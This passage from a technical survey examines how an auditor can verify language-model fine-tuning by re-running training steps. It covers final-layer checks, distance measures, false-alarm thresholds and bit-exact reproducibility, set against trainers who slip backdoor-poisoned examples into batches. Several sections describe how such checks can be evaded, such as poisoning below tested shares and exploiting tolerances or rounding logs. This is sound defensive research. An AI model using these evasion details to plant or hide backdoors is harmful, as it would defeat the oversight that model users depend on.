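An auditor who has to accept or reject a step needs to know how often the check will be wrong, and a ratio of averages doesn't show this. Suppose honest runs end up at distances of 8 to 12 from the auditor's result, averaging 10, and poisoned runs at distances of 9 to 17, averaging 13, which gives a ratio of 1.3. A threshold of 12 passes all the honest runs but also some of the poisoned ones, and a threshold of 9 catches nearly all the poisoned runs but rejects most of the honest ones. Seddik and colleagues don't report how many honest steps their threshold would reject or how many poisoned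 steps it would pass. They describe their statistical tests as a first step.

In *OVIG*, Su, Yao and colleagues (2026) did count false alarms for a check that compares gradients instead of weights. They set their tolerance using the first 100 steps of honest training on several kinds of hardware, then applied it to the next 3,000 honest steps. In the worst of four workloads, the check wrongly rejected 13 of those steps (0.433%). At that rate, an auditor who checked every step would falsely accuse the trainer about five times in each pass through the insurer's 20,000 letters, which make 1,250 batches of 16.

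Su and colleagues used ten types of graphics processor, whereas Seddik and colleagues used one and assume that trainer and auditor have identical hardware. Different hardware would lower the ratio, because it increases the honest distance in the denominator. If a poisoned batch gives a ratio of 2 on identical machines, and different machines double the noise, the ratio falls to about 1.3, assuming the noise is independent of the poison's effect. A check that works well in one laboratory could therefore become marginal for an auditor with an older machine.

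The tests also cover a narrow range of attacks. Both backdoors come from the same family, in which poisoned examples pair a trigger with an unwanted response, and the lowest poisoned share tested was 10%. One poisoned letter in a batch of 16 is about 6%, so an employee at the insurer's service could add several hundred poisoned letters, one per batch, and stay below that share. The largest of the four models, Falcon3 1B, has only about 1.7 billion parameters. Seddik and colleagues acknowledge that larger models and other kinds of training, such as reinforcement learning, still need testing.

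### The detection rate of 0.9

*The Power of Backdoor Absorption in Community Training*, a later paper by the same team (Seddik, Souihi and colleagues, 2026), says that PoTS cuts the time for checking a step to 30% "while maintaining a 0.9 detection rate". The 30% is the best case, measured on Falcon. The PoTS paper reports no detection rate, and its distance ratios can't be converted into one without knowing how much the honest and poisoned distances vary.

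Detection depends on the model, the poisoned share and the number of layers checked, so a single rate would be misleading. For Llama with a 10% poisoned share and only the head checked, the ratio barely changes, so the detection rate could be close to the false alarm rate. For Falcon with a large poisoned share and several layers checked, the detection rate could be close to 1.

The follow-up assumes the figure without testing it. It simulates the training of a small image classifier, with an auditor who catches 90% of the dishonest steps they check, and never runs a final-layer check. The assumption affects its conclusions. If the auditor checks a tenth of all steps, each poisoned step has a 9% chance of being caught, and a trainer is caught at the eleventh poisoned step on average. With a detection rate of 50%, it would be the twentieth. Seddik and colleagues stress in the follow-up that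 attackers can succeed with very few poisoned examples, a case the original experiments left out.

### Why the check fits LoRA poorly

The matrices that LoRA trains act as a small correction to weights that stay frozen. In place of a matrix W₀, the model uses

W = W₀ + s · P · Q

where P and Q are two thin matrices and s is a fixed scaling factor. For a matrix of 2,048 by 2,048 entries, or about 4.2 million weights, P and Q with a width of 8 have 32,768 entries between them, less than 1% as many. The saving in memory makes LoRA attractive to anyone who fine-tunes on modest hardware.

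Xia and colleagues used this width and applied the corrections to four matrices in the model's attention mechanism, the part that relates each token to earlier ones. The head never changes in such a run, so its distance ratio is zero divided by zero.

LoRA usually adds corrections to the last layers as well as the first, so an auditor could freeze the early corrections and recompute the late ones. Seddik and colleagues say that LoRA leaves both the head and the layers just below it unadjusted, which is too pessimistic about the layers below the head. The argument for checking single steps applies here too.

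The saving would be smaller, however. A LoRA step is already cheaper than a full one, since the trainer skips the weight gradients of the frozen matrices. It costs about 4 operations per parameter per token instead of 6. The auditor still needs the whole forward pass, at 2 operations, and has to send the error signal down through the head and the chosen layers, at 2 more for each parameter there. With f as the share of the parameters in those layers, the check costs

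(2 + 2f) / 4

of a LoRA step, which is never less than half. For the head and one further layer of Falcon3 1B, it comes to about 62%. Seddik and colleagues did not try this variant, so its sensitivity is unknown.

Other checks avoid the problem because they don't depend on the head. Xia and colleagues repeat the training of every trained part of the model. In LoRA runs on a model with 1.5 billion parameters, their auditor rejected a swapped batch, the kind of fraud PoTS is meant to catch. On a model with 7 billion, when directed to a step in which the trainer had skipped the update, it rejected that step. Jin and colleagues, who check blocks of layers, tested both full fine-tuning and LoRA. Su and colleagues also cover LoRA. A tolerance they set on one range of LoRA layers wrongly rejected at most 0.1% of honest intervals when applied to another range.

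### What other teams have tested

No one appears to have independently replicated PoTS. Xia and colleagues don't cite it, and Su and colleagues compare their method with three others but not with PoTS.

The closest independent evidence comes from *Backdoor Detection through Replicated Execution of Outsourced Training* (Jia, Wyllie and colleagues, 2025). Jia also led the work on Proof-of-Learning. In the paper's method, RTTD, a client without its own computing power sends the same short stretch of training to several cloud providers and compares the models they return. Honest providers should return similar models, so a provider that also inserts a backdoor should stand out. In an experiment where half the providers each inserted a different backdoor, RTTD identified 99.6% of those providers. The team tested five families of attack on image models and two on language models, including attacks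 designed to leave few traces inside the model.

The RTTD results support the general idea that repeated training separates poisoned updates from clean ones, and they cover a much wider range of attacks than Seddik and colleagues tried. They provide little evidence about the final layers, because RTTD compares whole models and worked best when it measured differences in the models' behavior rather than the distance between their weights. RTTD also assumes that the providers don't collude.

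Su and colleagues then attacked RTTD, Proof-of-Learning and a third method with a trainer who knows the acceptance rule and looks for the most harmful change that still passes. Each method failed in at least one setting. Proof-of-Learning failed even when the auditor repeated every single step and compared all the trained layers, so using short sequences isn't enough to protect a check that compares weights by a single distance. PoTS uses the same kind of distance on fewer layers. Because it requires identical hardware, it can use a tighter threshold, which would restrict such an attacker more, but nobody has measured by how much.

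## Measuring how far two sets of weights differ

An auditor who has repeated a training step holds two versions of the same weights and must decide whether they are close enough. With suitable software the two can match bit for bit, as they did in 2,100 steps that Xia and colleagues repeated on models of 7 to 14 billion parameters. Otherwise, rounding makes even honest runs of the same recipe differ slightly. The size of that difference is called the noise floor. The auditor therefore needs a measure that gives values well above the noise floor when the trainer has used different data, and a threshold between the noise floor and those values.

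### Five measures on one example

Suppose the layer being checked has only two weights, which are (3, 4) before the step. The auditor repeats the step and gets (2.997, 4.004). An honest trainer whose hardware rounds differently reports (2.99704, 4.00397), while a dishonest trainer who used a different batch reports (2.994, 4). In the formulas below, W₀ is the weights before the step, W₁ is the trainer's reported result, and Ŵ₁ is the auditor's result.

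PoTS uses the plain Euclidean distance:

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖₂

The honest trainer's two weights differ from the re-run's by 0.00004 and 0.00003, a Euclidean distance of 0.00005. The dishonest trainer's differ by 0.003 and 0.004, a distance of 0.005. Euclidean distance is the simplest measure, and it works well while the model, the layers and the learning rate stay the same. But a distance of 0.005 means little by itself, because distances grow with the learning rate and the number of weights.

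The distance ratio that Seddik and colleagues report is this distance divided by that of an honest run, whose result is W₁ʰ:

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖₂ / ‖Ŵ₁ − W₁ʰ‖₂

The ratio is 100 in the example. The learning rate and the size of the layer largely cancel out, so the ratio is useful for comparing models or choices of layers in a laboratory. In a real audit, the only run the auditor knows to be honest is their own, so they would have to repeat the step twice to get the denominator. If the two repeats agree exactly, the denominator is zero.

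Jin and colleagues use the relative Euclidean error, which divides by the length of the weights themselves:

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖₂ / ‖W₁‖₂

The weights have a length of about 5, so the dishonest trainer's error is 0.001. Rounding error grows in proportion to a number's size, so this measure suits a threshold based on the number format, which is how Jin and colleagues choose theirs. They compute the error for each layer and look at the largest, which keeps noise in the other layers from hiding a change in one. If one of 20 equal layers is at six times its noise floor and the rest are at theirs, the distance over all 20 layers is only √((36 + 19) / 20), or about 1.7, times the noise floor.

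In Proof-of-Learning, Jia and colleagues divide by a reference distance:

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖₂ / d_ref

Here d_ref is the distance between two fully trained models with the same architecture and data but different starting weights and data order. If d_ref is 10, the dishonest trainer scores 0.0005. The measure suits ownership disputes, where the question is whether two models are related at all. It suits fine-tuning poorly because few auditors can afford to train a language model from scratch twice to find d_ref.

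Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud (2023), in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data*, built on Proof-of-Learning to check which data went into a model. They divide the error by how far the weights moved, averaged over the two versions:

‖Ŵ₁ − W₁‖₂ / ½(‖Ŵ₁ − W₀‖₂ + ‖W₁ − W₀‖₂)

They apply this measure to whole segments between checkpoints, but it works equally well for one step. The auditor's weights moved by 0.005 and the dishonest trainer's by 0.006, an average of 0.0055. The two sets of weights ended up 0.005 apart, so the score is 0.005 / 0.0055, or 0.91. Scores range from 0 for identical results to 2 for updates in opposite directions. A trainer who skips the step and reports W₀ also gets 2. Dividing by the average movement stops a trainer from lowering the score by moving the weights much too far. A trainer who moved them a hundred times too far would get about 1 if we divided by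 the trainer's movement alone, but gets nearly 2 with the average.

| Measure | Honest trainer | Dishonest trainer |
|---|---|---|
| Euclidean distance | 0.00005 | 0.005 |
| Distance ratio | 1 | 100 |
| Relative Euclidean error | 0.00001 | 0.001 |
| Distance divided by d_ref | 0.000005 | 0.0005 |
| Distance divided by the movement | 0.01 | 0.91 |

### Why the denominator matters

The dishonest trainer's value is about 100 times the honest trainer's in every row of the table, so an auditor who calibrates the threshold on this step could use any of the measures. The choice of measure matters when the threshold comes from elsewhere, such as a rule for the number format or tests on another model.

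If the auditor tolerates an error of 0.2% of the weights' length, the dishonest trainer would pass, and so would a trainer who skipped the step, because the whole step moved the weights by only 0.1% of their length. If the auditor instead tolerates an error of 20% of the distance the weights moved, both fail by a wide margin, and the honest trainer still passes easily.

The reference distance has the same problem. The honest single-step error that Jia and colleagues measured, about 0.001 of d_ref, is twice the dishonest trainer's value in the example. They recommend setting the threshold anywhere between the largest honest error and d_ref, a thousandfold range in which only the very lowest values are useful against a poisoned batch. They also suggest setting it to the average size of a few updates. In the example this would be about 0.005, which would put the dishonest trainer's distance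 right at the threshold.

Dividing the distance by how far the weights moved is less reliable when the learning rate is close to zero, as it is at the start and end of many schedules. The weights then hardly move, and ordinary rounding can be large by comparison, so an auditor may have to skip those steps or use the plain distance.

The number format can also completely hide the effect of a training step. Bfloat16, a common 16-bit format, keeps only two to three significant digits. Near 0.02, its neighbouring values are about 0.00012 apart, so a weight of 0.02 that should change by 0.00005 rounds back to its old value. Training software often keeps a 32-bit copy of the weights for this reason, and the auditor should compare the 32-bit copies.

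### Alternatives to the Euclidean norm

Jia and colleagues tried three other measures of distance. The ℓ₁ norm adds up the absolute values of the differences, and the ℓ∞ norm takes the largest one. The cosine distance is 1 minus the cosine of the angle between the two weight vectors.

A change of 0.1 in one weight and a change of 0.0001 in each of a million weights both have a Euclidean norm of 0.1. Their ℓ₁ norms are 0.1 and 100, and their ℓ∞ norms are 0.1 and 0.0001. An auditor who suspects that someone edited a few weights by hand should therefore look at the ℓ∞ norm. Training on a different batch shifts most weights slightly, which is easier to detect with the ℓ₁ and Euclidean norms.

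For a single honest step, each of the three norms was about 0.001 after being divided by its own reference distance. Jia and colleagues also tested forged training records on one of their image classifiers. For these, the Euclidean norm was 0.048 and the ℓ∞ norm was 0.18, so the ℓ∞ norm, which measures the largest difference in any single weight, separated forged from honest records most clearly. Once the auditor has repeated the step, computing several norms takes almost no extra compute.

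The cosine distance can mislead when applied to the weights. In the example with two weights, the dishonest trainer's error of (0.003, 0.004) points in almost the same direction as the weights, so it changes their length but hardly their angle, and the cosine distance is about 5 × 10⁻¹³. The honest trainer's rounding error is at a right angle to the weights and gives a distance of 5 × 10⁻¹¹, a hundred times larger. Applying the measure to the updates instead fixes this, giving 0.4 for the dishonest trainer and 0.000004 for the honest one.

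### What Adam does to the distance

The optimizer has a large effect on both the noise floor and the trace of a poisoned batch. At the first step of a run, a correction scales AdamW's empty running averages m and v up to g and g², where g is the gradient. The first update is therefore

−η · g / √(g²) = −η · sign(g)

apart from weight decay and a tiny constant in the denominator.

Two runs from the same state therefore differ by 2η wherever a gradient has changed sign, and k flipped signs give a distance of

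√(k · (2η)²) = 2η√k

At Seddik and colleagues' learning rate of 0.00005, a million flips therefore give the distance of 0.1 mentioned earlier. If the 268 million weights in the head of Falcon3 1B have a typical size of 0.02, the head's total length is about 328, and this distance is 0.03% of it. The distance is 12% of the length of the step itself, which is 0.00005 × √268,000,000, or about 0.82.

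Rounding can also flip the sign of a gradient. A gradient is a sum of many contributions, and computers round after each addition, so the result depends on the order. Suppose a chip keeps three significant digits and the contributions are 1.00, 0.006, −1.00 and −0.007. In that order, the first two add up to 1.006, which rounds to 1.01. Adding −1.00 leaves 0.01, and adding −0.007 leaves 0.003. Another chip that adds 1.00 and −1.00 first gets −0.001. If both chips start with the same weight, plain gradient descent leaves their copies 0.004η apart, but AdamW's first step leaves them 2η apart, the same gap as if a poisoned example had flipped the sign.

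For a rough estimate of this effect, assume that the 16 examples in a batch contribute independent, normally distributed gradients centred on zero, and that rounding changes the batch's gradient by 1%. Rounding then flips about 0.3% of the signs, or about 850,000 in Falcon's head, while swapping one of the 16 examples flips about 11%, or 30 million. Later in the run, with β₁ = 0.9, the current batch supplies only a tenth of the average m, so a near-zero gradient that changes sign hardly affects the update.

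| | Honest repeat | One of 16 examples swapped |
|---|---|---|
| First step, distance | 0.092 | 0.55 |
| First step, divided by the movement | 0.11 | 0.67 |
| Later step, distance | 0.0008 | 0.029 |
| Later step, divided by the movement | 0.004 | 0.15 |

The distance ratio is about 6 at the first step and about 35 later. Plain gradient descent would give 35 in both cases, but AdamW reduces the ratio at the first step to roughly its square root. The first step is the only one the auditor can re-run without optimizer averages from the trainer, but it is also the step where AdamW weakens the evidence most.

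The table also shows why a fixed threshold on the plain distance is risky. A limit of 0.1 is about right for the first step, but later in the run it would miss the swapped example, whose distance is only 0.029. A limit of 0.13 on the distance divided by the movement would work at both points.

Real gradients don't fit this model exactly. Examples from the same task push the weights in similar directions, so one swapped letter may flip fewer signs. In the head, most rows belong to tokens with almost no probability, and their gradients can be so small that the constant in AdamW's denominator, typically 10⁻⁸, matters. A weight with a gradient of 10⁻⁸ moves by only half the learning rate, so both kinds of flips have less effect on it. The exact ratios will therefore vary, and an auditor has to measure the noise floor instead of calculating it.

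### Setting the threshold

Seddik and colleagues repeat the auditor's training several times with different randomness, collect the distances between the runs and take a high quantile as the threshold. If the auditor picks the 99th percentile, 1% of honest distances exceed the threshold, so the check rejects 1% of honest steps.

If the threshold flags 1% of honest steps, an auditor who checks 1,000 steps of an honest run should expect 10 false alarms. If the steps are independent, the chance of no false alarms is 0.99¹⁰⁰⁰, or about 1 in 23,000.

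| Quantile of honest distances | Expected false alarms in 1,000 steps | Chance of at least one |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 10 | over 99.99% |
| 99.9% | 1 | 63% |
| 99.99% | 0.1 | 10% |
| 99.995% | 0.05 | 5% |

To keep the chance of falsely accusing an honest trainer at 5% over 1,000 steps, the auditor needs a threshold distance that only 1 honest step in 20,000 exceeds, which is the 99.995% quantile. Measuring it directly would take well over 20,000 honest repeats, far more work than the audit itself. With 200 repeats, the highest threshold the auditor can take directly from the data is the largest distance seen. The next honest step has a 1 in 201 chance of exceeding that distance, so the auditor should expect about five false alarms in 1,000 steps.

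One way to reduce false alarms is to set the threshold at the largest honest distance multiplied by a safety factor. This makes the check less sensitive. A factor of 3 does little harm if poisoned steps lie at 35 times the noise floor, but it would make the check useless if they lie at 1.3 times. Another way is to repeat every rejected step. If the noise is independent each time, a false alarm rate of 1% drops to 0.01%. Repeating doesn't help if the trainer's chip always adds numbers in a different order from the auditor's, because the second run will show the same difference.

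The honest repeats must also resemble the steps under audit. Over millions of weights, random rounding errors largely average out, so repeating one step a hundred times may give nearly the same distance each time. Most of the variation comes from differences between batches, stages of training and machines. Jia and colleagues say the right threshold depends on the hardware, the architecture, the dataset, the number of steps between checkpoints and the training settings. For the insurer's model, the auditor should calibrate on letters like the insurer's, with the same learning-rate schedule and on the types of chip that the trainer may use.

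### A tolerance for each operation

A single threshold for a whole layer has to cover many calculations with different amounts of noise. *TAO* (Yao, Su and colleagues, 2026) sets a separate tolerance for each operation in a network, such as a matrix multiplication or softmax. The method checks the outputs of finished models, not training.

One kind of tolerance comes from the rules of computer arithmetic. When a computer adds n numbers one after another, the error is at most about (n − 1) · u times the sum of their absolute values, where u is the largest relative error of a single rounding. For 2,048 numbers in 32-bit format, this is about 0.012% of that sum. Because rounding errors partly cancel, a statistical version of the bound replaces n − 1 with 4√(n − 1), which gives about 0.001% and holds with at least 99.93% probability.

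The other kind of limit comes from measurement. Yao and colleagues ran 50 inputs through each model on four types of graphics processor and compared the results of every operation between each pair of processors. For each operation, they recorded the size of the errors at various percentiles and set the limit at each percentile to 3 times the highest value recorded there. An operation fails if its errors exceed the limit at any percentile. One large error exceeds the limit at the top of the range and many small ones exceed it in the middle, so the auditor doesn't have to choose between the ℓ∞ norm and the others.

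For language models, the measured errors were 100 to 1,000 times smaller than the theoretical bounds. In simulated attacks on Qwen3-8B, a model with 8 billion parameters, a cheat altered intermediate results within the tolerance to change the model's next token. The cheat succeeded in up to 12.6% of attempts under the worst-case bounds and up to 2.4% under the statistical ones, but never under tolerances based on the measured errors. Those tolerances also raised no false alarms on 1,000 honest inputs, although the true rate could still be as high as about 0.3%.

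Training would be a natural next use for the finer tolerances, since the backward pass also consists largely of matrix multiplications. But Yao and colleagues tested only forward passes in 32-bit format, and an auditor would need the trainer's intermediate results as well as the weights. The tolerances are promising but have not yet been tested as a defence against poisoned fine-tuning.

### What a small distance leaves open

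Later work has defeated Proof-of-Learning checks that accept results within a tolerance. Chang, Jiang and colleagues (2025) call this weakness unfixed in *Towards Understanding and Enhancing Security of Proof-of-Training for DNN Model Ownership Verification*. A small distance between two sets of weights also does not identify the data behind a training step, as Thudi, Jia and colleagues (2021) argue in *On the Necessity of Auditable Algorithmic Definitions for Machine Unlearning*.

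Choi and colleagues respond by requiring the trainer to commit in advance to a random seed, which fixes the starting weights and the order of the data, so the trainer can't look for a convenient batch afterwards. The insurer is well placed to insist on this because it supplies the letters and can fix their order before the run. Choi and colleagues report that their combined checks caught all the attacks on Proof-of-Learning known in 2023, but they don't prove that new attacks will fail.

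The auditor can also test directly whether the model trained on the declared data, without measuring any distance between weights. A model does unusually well on examples it has just seen. For each declared example, the auditor subtracts the model's loss on it from the average loss on examples kept out of training. In experiments with GPT-2 and Pythia, two families of small language models, this score was on average highest at the first checkpoint after the model had trained on the example. Suppose the insurer's model's average loss on unseen letters stays at 2.0, while its loss on a declared letter falls from 2.0 to 1.7 over the segment. The score for that letter then rises from 0 to 0.3. If the trainer left the letter out, its score should not jump like this.

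The auditor can estimate from a sample of these jumps how much declared data the trainer left out. By definition, 10% of unseen letters have jumps in the lowest tenth for unseen letters. If only 2% of the declared letters fall that low, the trainer left out at most about 2 / 10, or 20%, of them. The test takes little enough computation to run on every segment, and in the best case the whole set of checks added 1.3% to the computation of the original training. But a limit of 20% is far too loose to reveal one missing letter in a batch of 16, and the estimate can't detect poisoned letters that the trainer added while keeping all the declared ones.

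Choi and colleagues acknowledge that a check using much less compute than the training will almost certainly miss a false record that differs in only a few examples. A backdoor may need only a few. Repeating a step can still expose one swapped letter if the auditor picks the affected step and the noise floor is low enough.

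## Making a re-run match bit for bit

An auditor can lower the noise floor to zero by making the re-run match the original bit for bit. This requires the auditor and the trainer to remove everything that could make two honest runs differ.

### Why honest runs differ

Because of rounding, the order of addition can change a sum, sometimes drastically. *HAWKEYE* (Badash, Boneh and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of adding 65,504, −65,504 and 1 in the 16-bit format FP16, in which the largest neighboring values are 32 apart. If the machine adds from left to right, the first two numbers cancel and the sum is 1. If it adds −65,504 and 1 first, the result rounds back to −65,504, and adding 65,504 then gives 0.

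A graphics processor may have to add thousands of numbers to compute each entry of a matrix product, and it splits the work among many parallel units. Srivastava, Arora and Boneh (2024), in *Optimistic Verifiable Training by Controlling Hardware Nondeterminism*, explain that the split, and so the order of addition, depends on the number and size of these units and on how long each waits for memory. *Accelerating the Mitigation of LLM Inference Nondeterminism Across GPU Architectures* (2026) found that the chip maker's library also uses different kernels (the small programs that run on the chip) for different models of chip. The order can vary even on one machine, which *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) attributes to atomic additions, where parallel units add to a shared total in whatever order they finish.

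Differences between chips can also prevent an exact match. *OPEN-1B* (Donaghy, Wilcox and colleagues, 2026) points out that some chips round once when computing a × b + c, while others round twice. Apple's graphics processors replace extremely small numbers with zero, while NVIDIA's keep them by default. The same random seed can also give different numbers on different chips. Srivastava's team found that PyTorch, a widely used training framework, drew identical random numbers on five types of chip for up to 40,960 draws, but at 40,961 one type deviated.

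### Repeatability on one machine and across machines

Most training frameworks have a deterministic mode, in which a computation gives the same result each time on the same machine with the same software. Donaghy and colleagues distinguish this from bitwise reproducibility, which also requires the same bits on different hardware. PyTorch's documentation page *Reproducibility* (2026) describes settings that reduce variation on a given device and release, but PyTorch does not guarantee reproducible results across releases or platforms.

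Srivastava and colleagues could repeat a run exactly on one type of chip but not across types. Honest runs on different types ended with weights 1.1 apart in Euclidean distance, compared with 133.2 for runs with the data in a different order. An auditor would easily notice a reshuffled dataset, but might mistake the effect of a swapped letter for a hardware difference if it moved the weights by less than 1.1.

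For the insurer's model, repeatability is enough if the auditor can rent the same type of chip and install the same software. An auditor with other hardware needs bitwise reproducibility.

### What exact matching changes

When honest runs give identical bits, the auditor can set the threshold to zero and accept no difference at all. The trainer commits to a hash of the training state, typically 32 bytes long, after each step. The auditor repeats a step, hashes the result and compares the two hashes. Rounding no longer causes false alarms, and a dishonest trainer can't search for a harmful change small enough to pass. Xia and colleagues reject tolerances for this last reason.

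Exact matching helps most when someone alters only a small part of a large batch. For most of the OPEN-1B run, a batch held 1,152 sequences, so one altered sequence would make up less than 0.1% of the examples used to compute the gradient. A comparison that allows for rounding differences could easily miss that change, but a hash changes if even one stored bit differs.

Rounding to bfloat16 can hide a small update, so it matters what the trainer stores. Donaghy and colleagues store weights in bfloat16 but keep AdamW's running averages in 32-bit format, and they hash both. Suppose the altered sequence changes one weight's gradient by 0.001. With β₁ = 0.9, the running average of that gradient, m, changes by 0.0001. If m is about 0.2, that change is thousands of times the gap between neighbouring 32-bit numbers, so the hash changes even if the stored weight doesn't.

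An auditor can't tell from a hash mismatch how much the weights differ or why. A faulty memory chip, a library update and a poisoned batch can all change the hash. The auditor should therefore also have access to the trainer's weights, so they can measure the difference and look for its cause.

### Copying the trainer's rounding

Srivastava and colleagues proposed a way for an auditor to reproduce a trainer's results bit for bit on a different chip. The trainer and the auditor both compute in 64-bit format and round the output of every layer to 32 bits, in the hope that the hardware affects only the digits that rounding removes.

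Rounding almost makes the two runs match, but it fails when their results fall on either side of a rounding boundary. Suppose, for simplicity, that both parties round to whole numbers. If the trainer's chip gives 2.4999 and the auditor's gives 2.5001, they continue with 2 and 3, and the difference spreads through the later layers. To prevent this, the trainer logs the direction of rounding, in this case "down", and the auditor rounds the same way and also gets 2.

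The auditor would create new errors by following the log every time. If the trainer has 3.0001 and rounds down to 3 while the auditor has 2.9999, an auditor who also rounded down would get 2. So the trainer logs "ignore" for values that are close to their rounded value, and the auditor rounds those normally.

With this method, an image classifier and a fine-tuned GPT-2 were identical when re-run across every pairing of three types of NVIDIA chip. The auditor corrected only about 20 values per step of GPT-2. But nobody can tell in advance which values will need correcting, so the trainer logs tens of millions of decisions, about 20 megabytes per step for a model with 117 million parameters. A step that normally took 8 seconds took the trainer 11 seconds and the auditor 13.5.

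The log lets a dishonest trainer choose among up to 2ⁿ slightly different models, where n is the number of values that lie close enough to a rounding boundary. All of these models come from the declared data and settings, so Srivastava and colleagues argue that the trainer can't plant an arbitrary backdoor this way, though they leave a full analysis to future work.

In their scheme, the auditor repeats the whole run and must then prove to a third party, such as a court, where the trainer cheated. Each side builds a tree of hashes. The leaves are hashes of successive checkpoints, and every node above them is a hash of the two nodes below. If the top hashes differ, the parties compare the hashes at the top of the left branches. They go left if those differ and right if they match, and repeat this until they reach the first checkpoint on which they disagree. For the insurer's 1,250 steps, with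 a hash after every step, this takes about 11 comparisons. The court then has to repeat only the step that produced that checkpoint.

### Fixing the order of operations

*Verde* (Arun, St. Arnaud and colleagues, 2025) instead makes every chip add in the same order. Each entry of a matrix product is a separate sum, so its software library, RepOps, computes many entries at once. Within each entry, it adds the products one at a time, from first to last. This leaves part of the chip idle when matrices are small, because there are too few entries to use all of it.

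Verde uses the library to settle disputes. A client gives the same job to two trainers, and if their results differ, a referee finds out who is wrong. Both trainers send hashes of their checkpoints, and the referee looks for the first pair that differs. The trainers re-run the training between that checkpoint and the previous one, saving checkpoints more often, and repeat this until they have narrowed the dispute to one step. With 20 checkpoints per round, the re-running comes to less than 6% of the original job.

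The trainers then send hashes of the inputs and outputs of each operation in that step. The referee finds the first operation on which they disagree, such as a matrix multiplication, and recomputes only that operation. The client gets the right result as long as at least one trainer is honest.

With RepOps, LoRA fine-tuning of an 8-billion-parameter Llama model took 126% longer. Full training of a 1-billion-parameter model took 67% longer on an A100 and 374% longer on a T4, a much smaller chip. A client who hires two trainers for the 8-billion-parameter job therefore pays for about 4.5 times the usual computation. An auditor who repeats only selected steps avoids the second full run, but the trainer must still use the slower operations throughout. This version of RepOps also supports only 32-bit numbers and one graphics processor per trainer.

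### Imitating the chip

Badash and colleagues built Hawkeye, a system that lets the trainer keep using ordinary fast kernels while the auditor reproduces their arithmetic on a CPU. NVIDIA doesn't fully document how addition and rounding work in its tensor cores, the units that multiply small blocks of matrices, so the team inferred the details from the results of specially chosen sums.

In one test, the chip adds 1, −1 and a tiny number, 2⁻ᶜ. The exact answer is 2⁻ᶜ, but if c is too large, the chip loses the tiny number when it lines up the digits. Ampere-generation chips kept it up to c = 24, which shows how many digits they keep. Other tests showed that Ampere chips add the first eight products to the running total, then add the next eight to the result. The newer Hopper chips add all 16 products to the total at once. Both cut off extra digits instead of rounding to the nearest value.

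A CPU program that follows these rules matched the chips exactly on 100,000 random products of 16 × 16 matrices. In one of the paper's examples, though, the sum 65,504 + 0.001 − 65,504 + 0.001 came to 0.0020 on an A100, an Ampere chip, while the rules for Ampere give 0. The chip may have used a different routine for that sum.

Imitation is slow. Multiplying two 4,096 × 4,096 matrices took 41 to 53 seconds on a laptop-class processor. A training step of Falcon3 1B on 2,048 tokens needs about as much arithmetic as 125 of these multiplications, so it would take around 1.7 hours. Repeating only the computation needed to check the head would take about 50 minutes, which is tolerable for a few steps.

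Badash and colleagues have not yet built the method into a complete model. They leave the attention mechanism to future work, and their tests used their own kernels. An auditor would also need to know how the trainer's library divides large matrices into blocks and in what order it adds the results.

### Replaying a step of pretraining

Donaghy and colleagues used a later version of RepOps to train OPEN-1B, a language model with 1.6 billion parameters, from scratch on 400 billion tokens. They released the data, the code, a hash for every step and a checkpoint for every hundredth step. Anyone can repeat a step on an NVIDIA chip, an Apple computer or an ordinary CPU and compare its hash with the released one.

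Besides fixing the order of addition, the library always rounds a × b + c twice, once after multiplying and once after adding. It also replaces extremely small numbers with zero on every machine, because Apple's chips already do so. It calculates each random number directly from the seed and the number's position in the sequence, so the result doesn't depend on how a chip divides the work.

The original run used 48 graphics processors in six machines, and a single device has to reproduce their combined result. The data come in a fixed order that doesn't depend on the number of processors. During a replay, the device works through each processor's share in turn. It adds up the gradients from the eight processors of one machine in a fixed order, then combines the six machines' totals as the cluster did:

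((g₁ + g₂) + (g₃ + g₄)) + (g₅ + g₆)

Adding g₁ through g₆ in order would round differently and fail the check. *Deterministic Inference across Tensor Parallel Sizes That Eliminates Training-Inference Mismatch* (2025) uses a similar fixed tree to make a model's outputs independent of the number of processors.

At the speeds Donaghy and colleagues report, a single H100 would take about 15 minutes to replay each step in most of the run. To check step 150, an auditor has to start from the checkpoint at step 100, and replaying those 50 steps takes about half a day. With the insurer's batches, which are over 2,000 times smaller, a step on a model of this size would take seconds.

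The team tested the method on their own cluster by restarting the run several times and comparing hashes where the segments overlapped. They do not report how many steps others have replayed on different hardware.

### What exactness costs

OPEN-1B trained 6.8 times slower than standard PyTorch on one machine and 5.2 times slower on six. The comparison favored OPEN-1B, which used fast 8-bit arithmetic for most of its matrix multiplications while the PyTorch version used bfloat16. When both used bfloat16, OPEN-1B was 12.2 times slower on one machine. Hashing added another 6 seconds per step, which the team expects to nearly eliminate by moving it from the CPU to the GPU.

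Matching a re-run exactly takes much less work when the auditor has the same type of chip and software as the trainer. Xia and colleagues fine-tuned a 7-billion-parameter model with LoRA and deterministic kernels. This took 13.4% more time with texts of 512 tokens, 25.9% more with 1,024 and 49.9% more with 2,048. Nearly all of the increase came from the kernels, while hashing and saving records added less than 1%. The increase probably grows with length because attention takes up a larger share of the work in long texts.

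Under these conditions, Xia and colleagues matched 2,100 steps bit for bit: 900 on Qwen2.5-7B, 900 on Llama-3.1-8B and 300 on Qwen2.5-14B. With the deterministic kernels, the 7B and 8B models' accuracy at predicting the next token stayed within 0.011 percentage points of normal training.

| Method | Where results match | Trainer's time compared with normal training |
|---|---|---|
| Xia and colleagues | Same type of chip and software | 1.13 to 1.5 times |
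| Srivastava and colleagues | Three types of NVIDIA chip | 1.2 to 1.4 times |
| Arun and colleagues, LoRA on 8B | Different NVIDIA chips | 2.3 times |
| Donaghy and colleagues | NVIDIA and Apple chips, CPUs | 5.2 to 6.8 times |
| Badash and colleagues | NVIDIA chip and CPU, matrix products only | Unchanged |

The table gives only a rough ranking because the models, number formats and tasks differ. OPEN-1B's high overhead may be due as much to immature software as to any basic limit. *Taming Bitwise Behavior in GPU Kernels with Tensor Core* (2026) cites a loss of about 20% in matrix-multiplication speed for kernels that keep the same order of operations at every batch size. DeepSeek-V4's developers report that they made training deterministic with minimal overhead, though they don't claim that other types of hardware would give the same bits.

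### Combining exactness with final-layer checks

A check of the final layers could use a hash instead of a distance. For a model with a separate head, the head's new weights depend on the forward pass through the entire model (including the frozen layers), the loss, the head's gradient and the optimizer's update. The re-run has to reproduce all of these exactly for the hashes to match.

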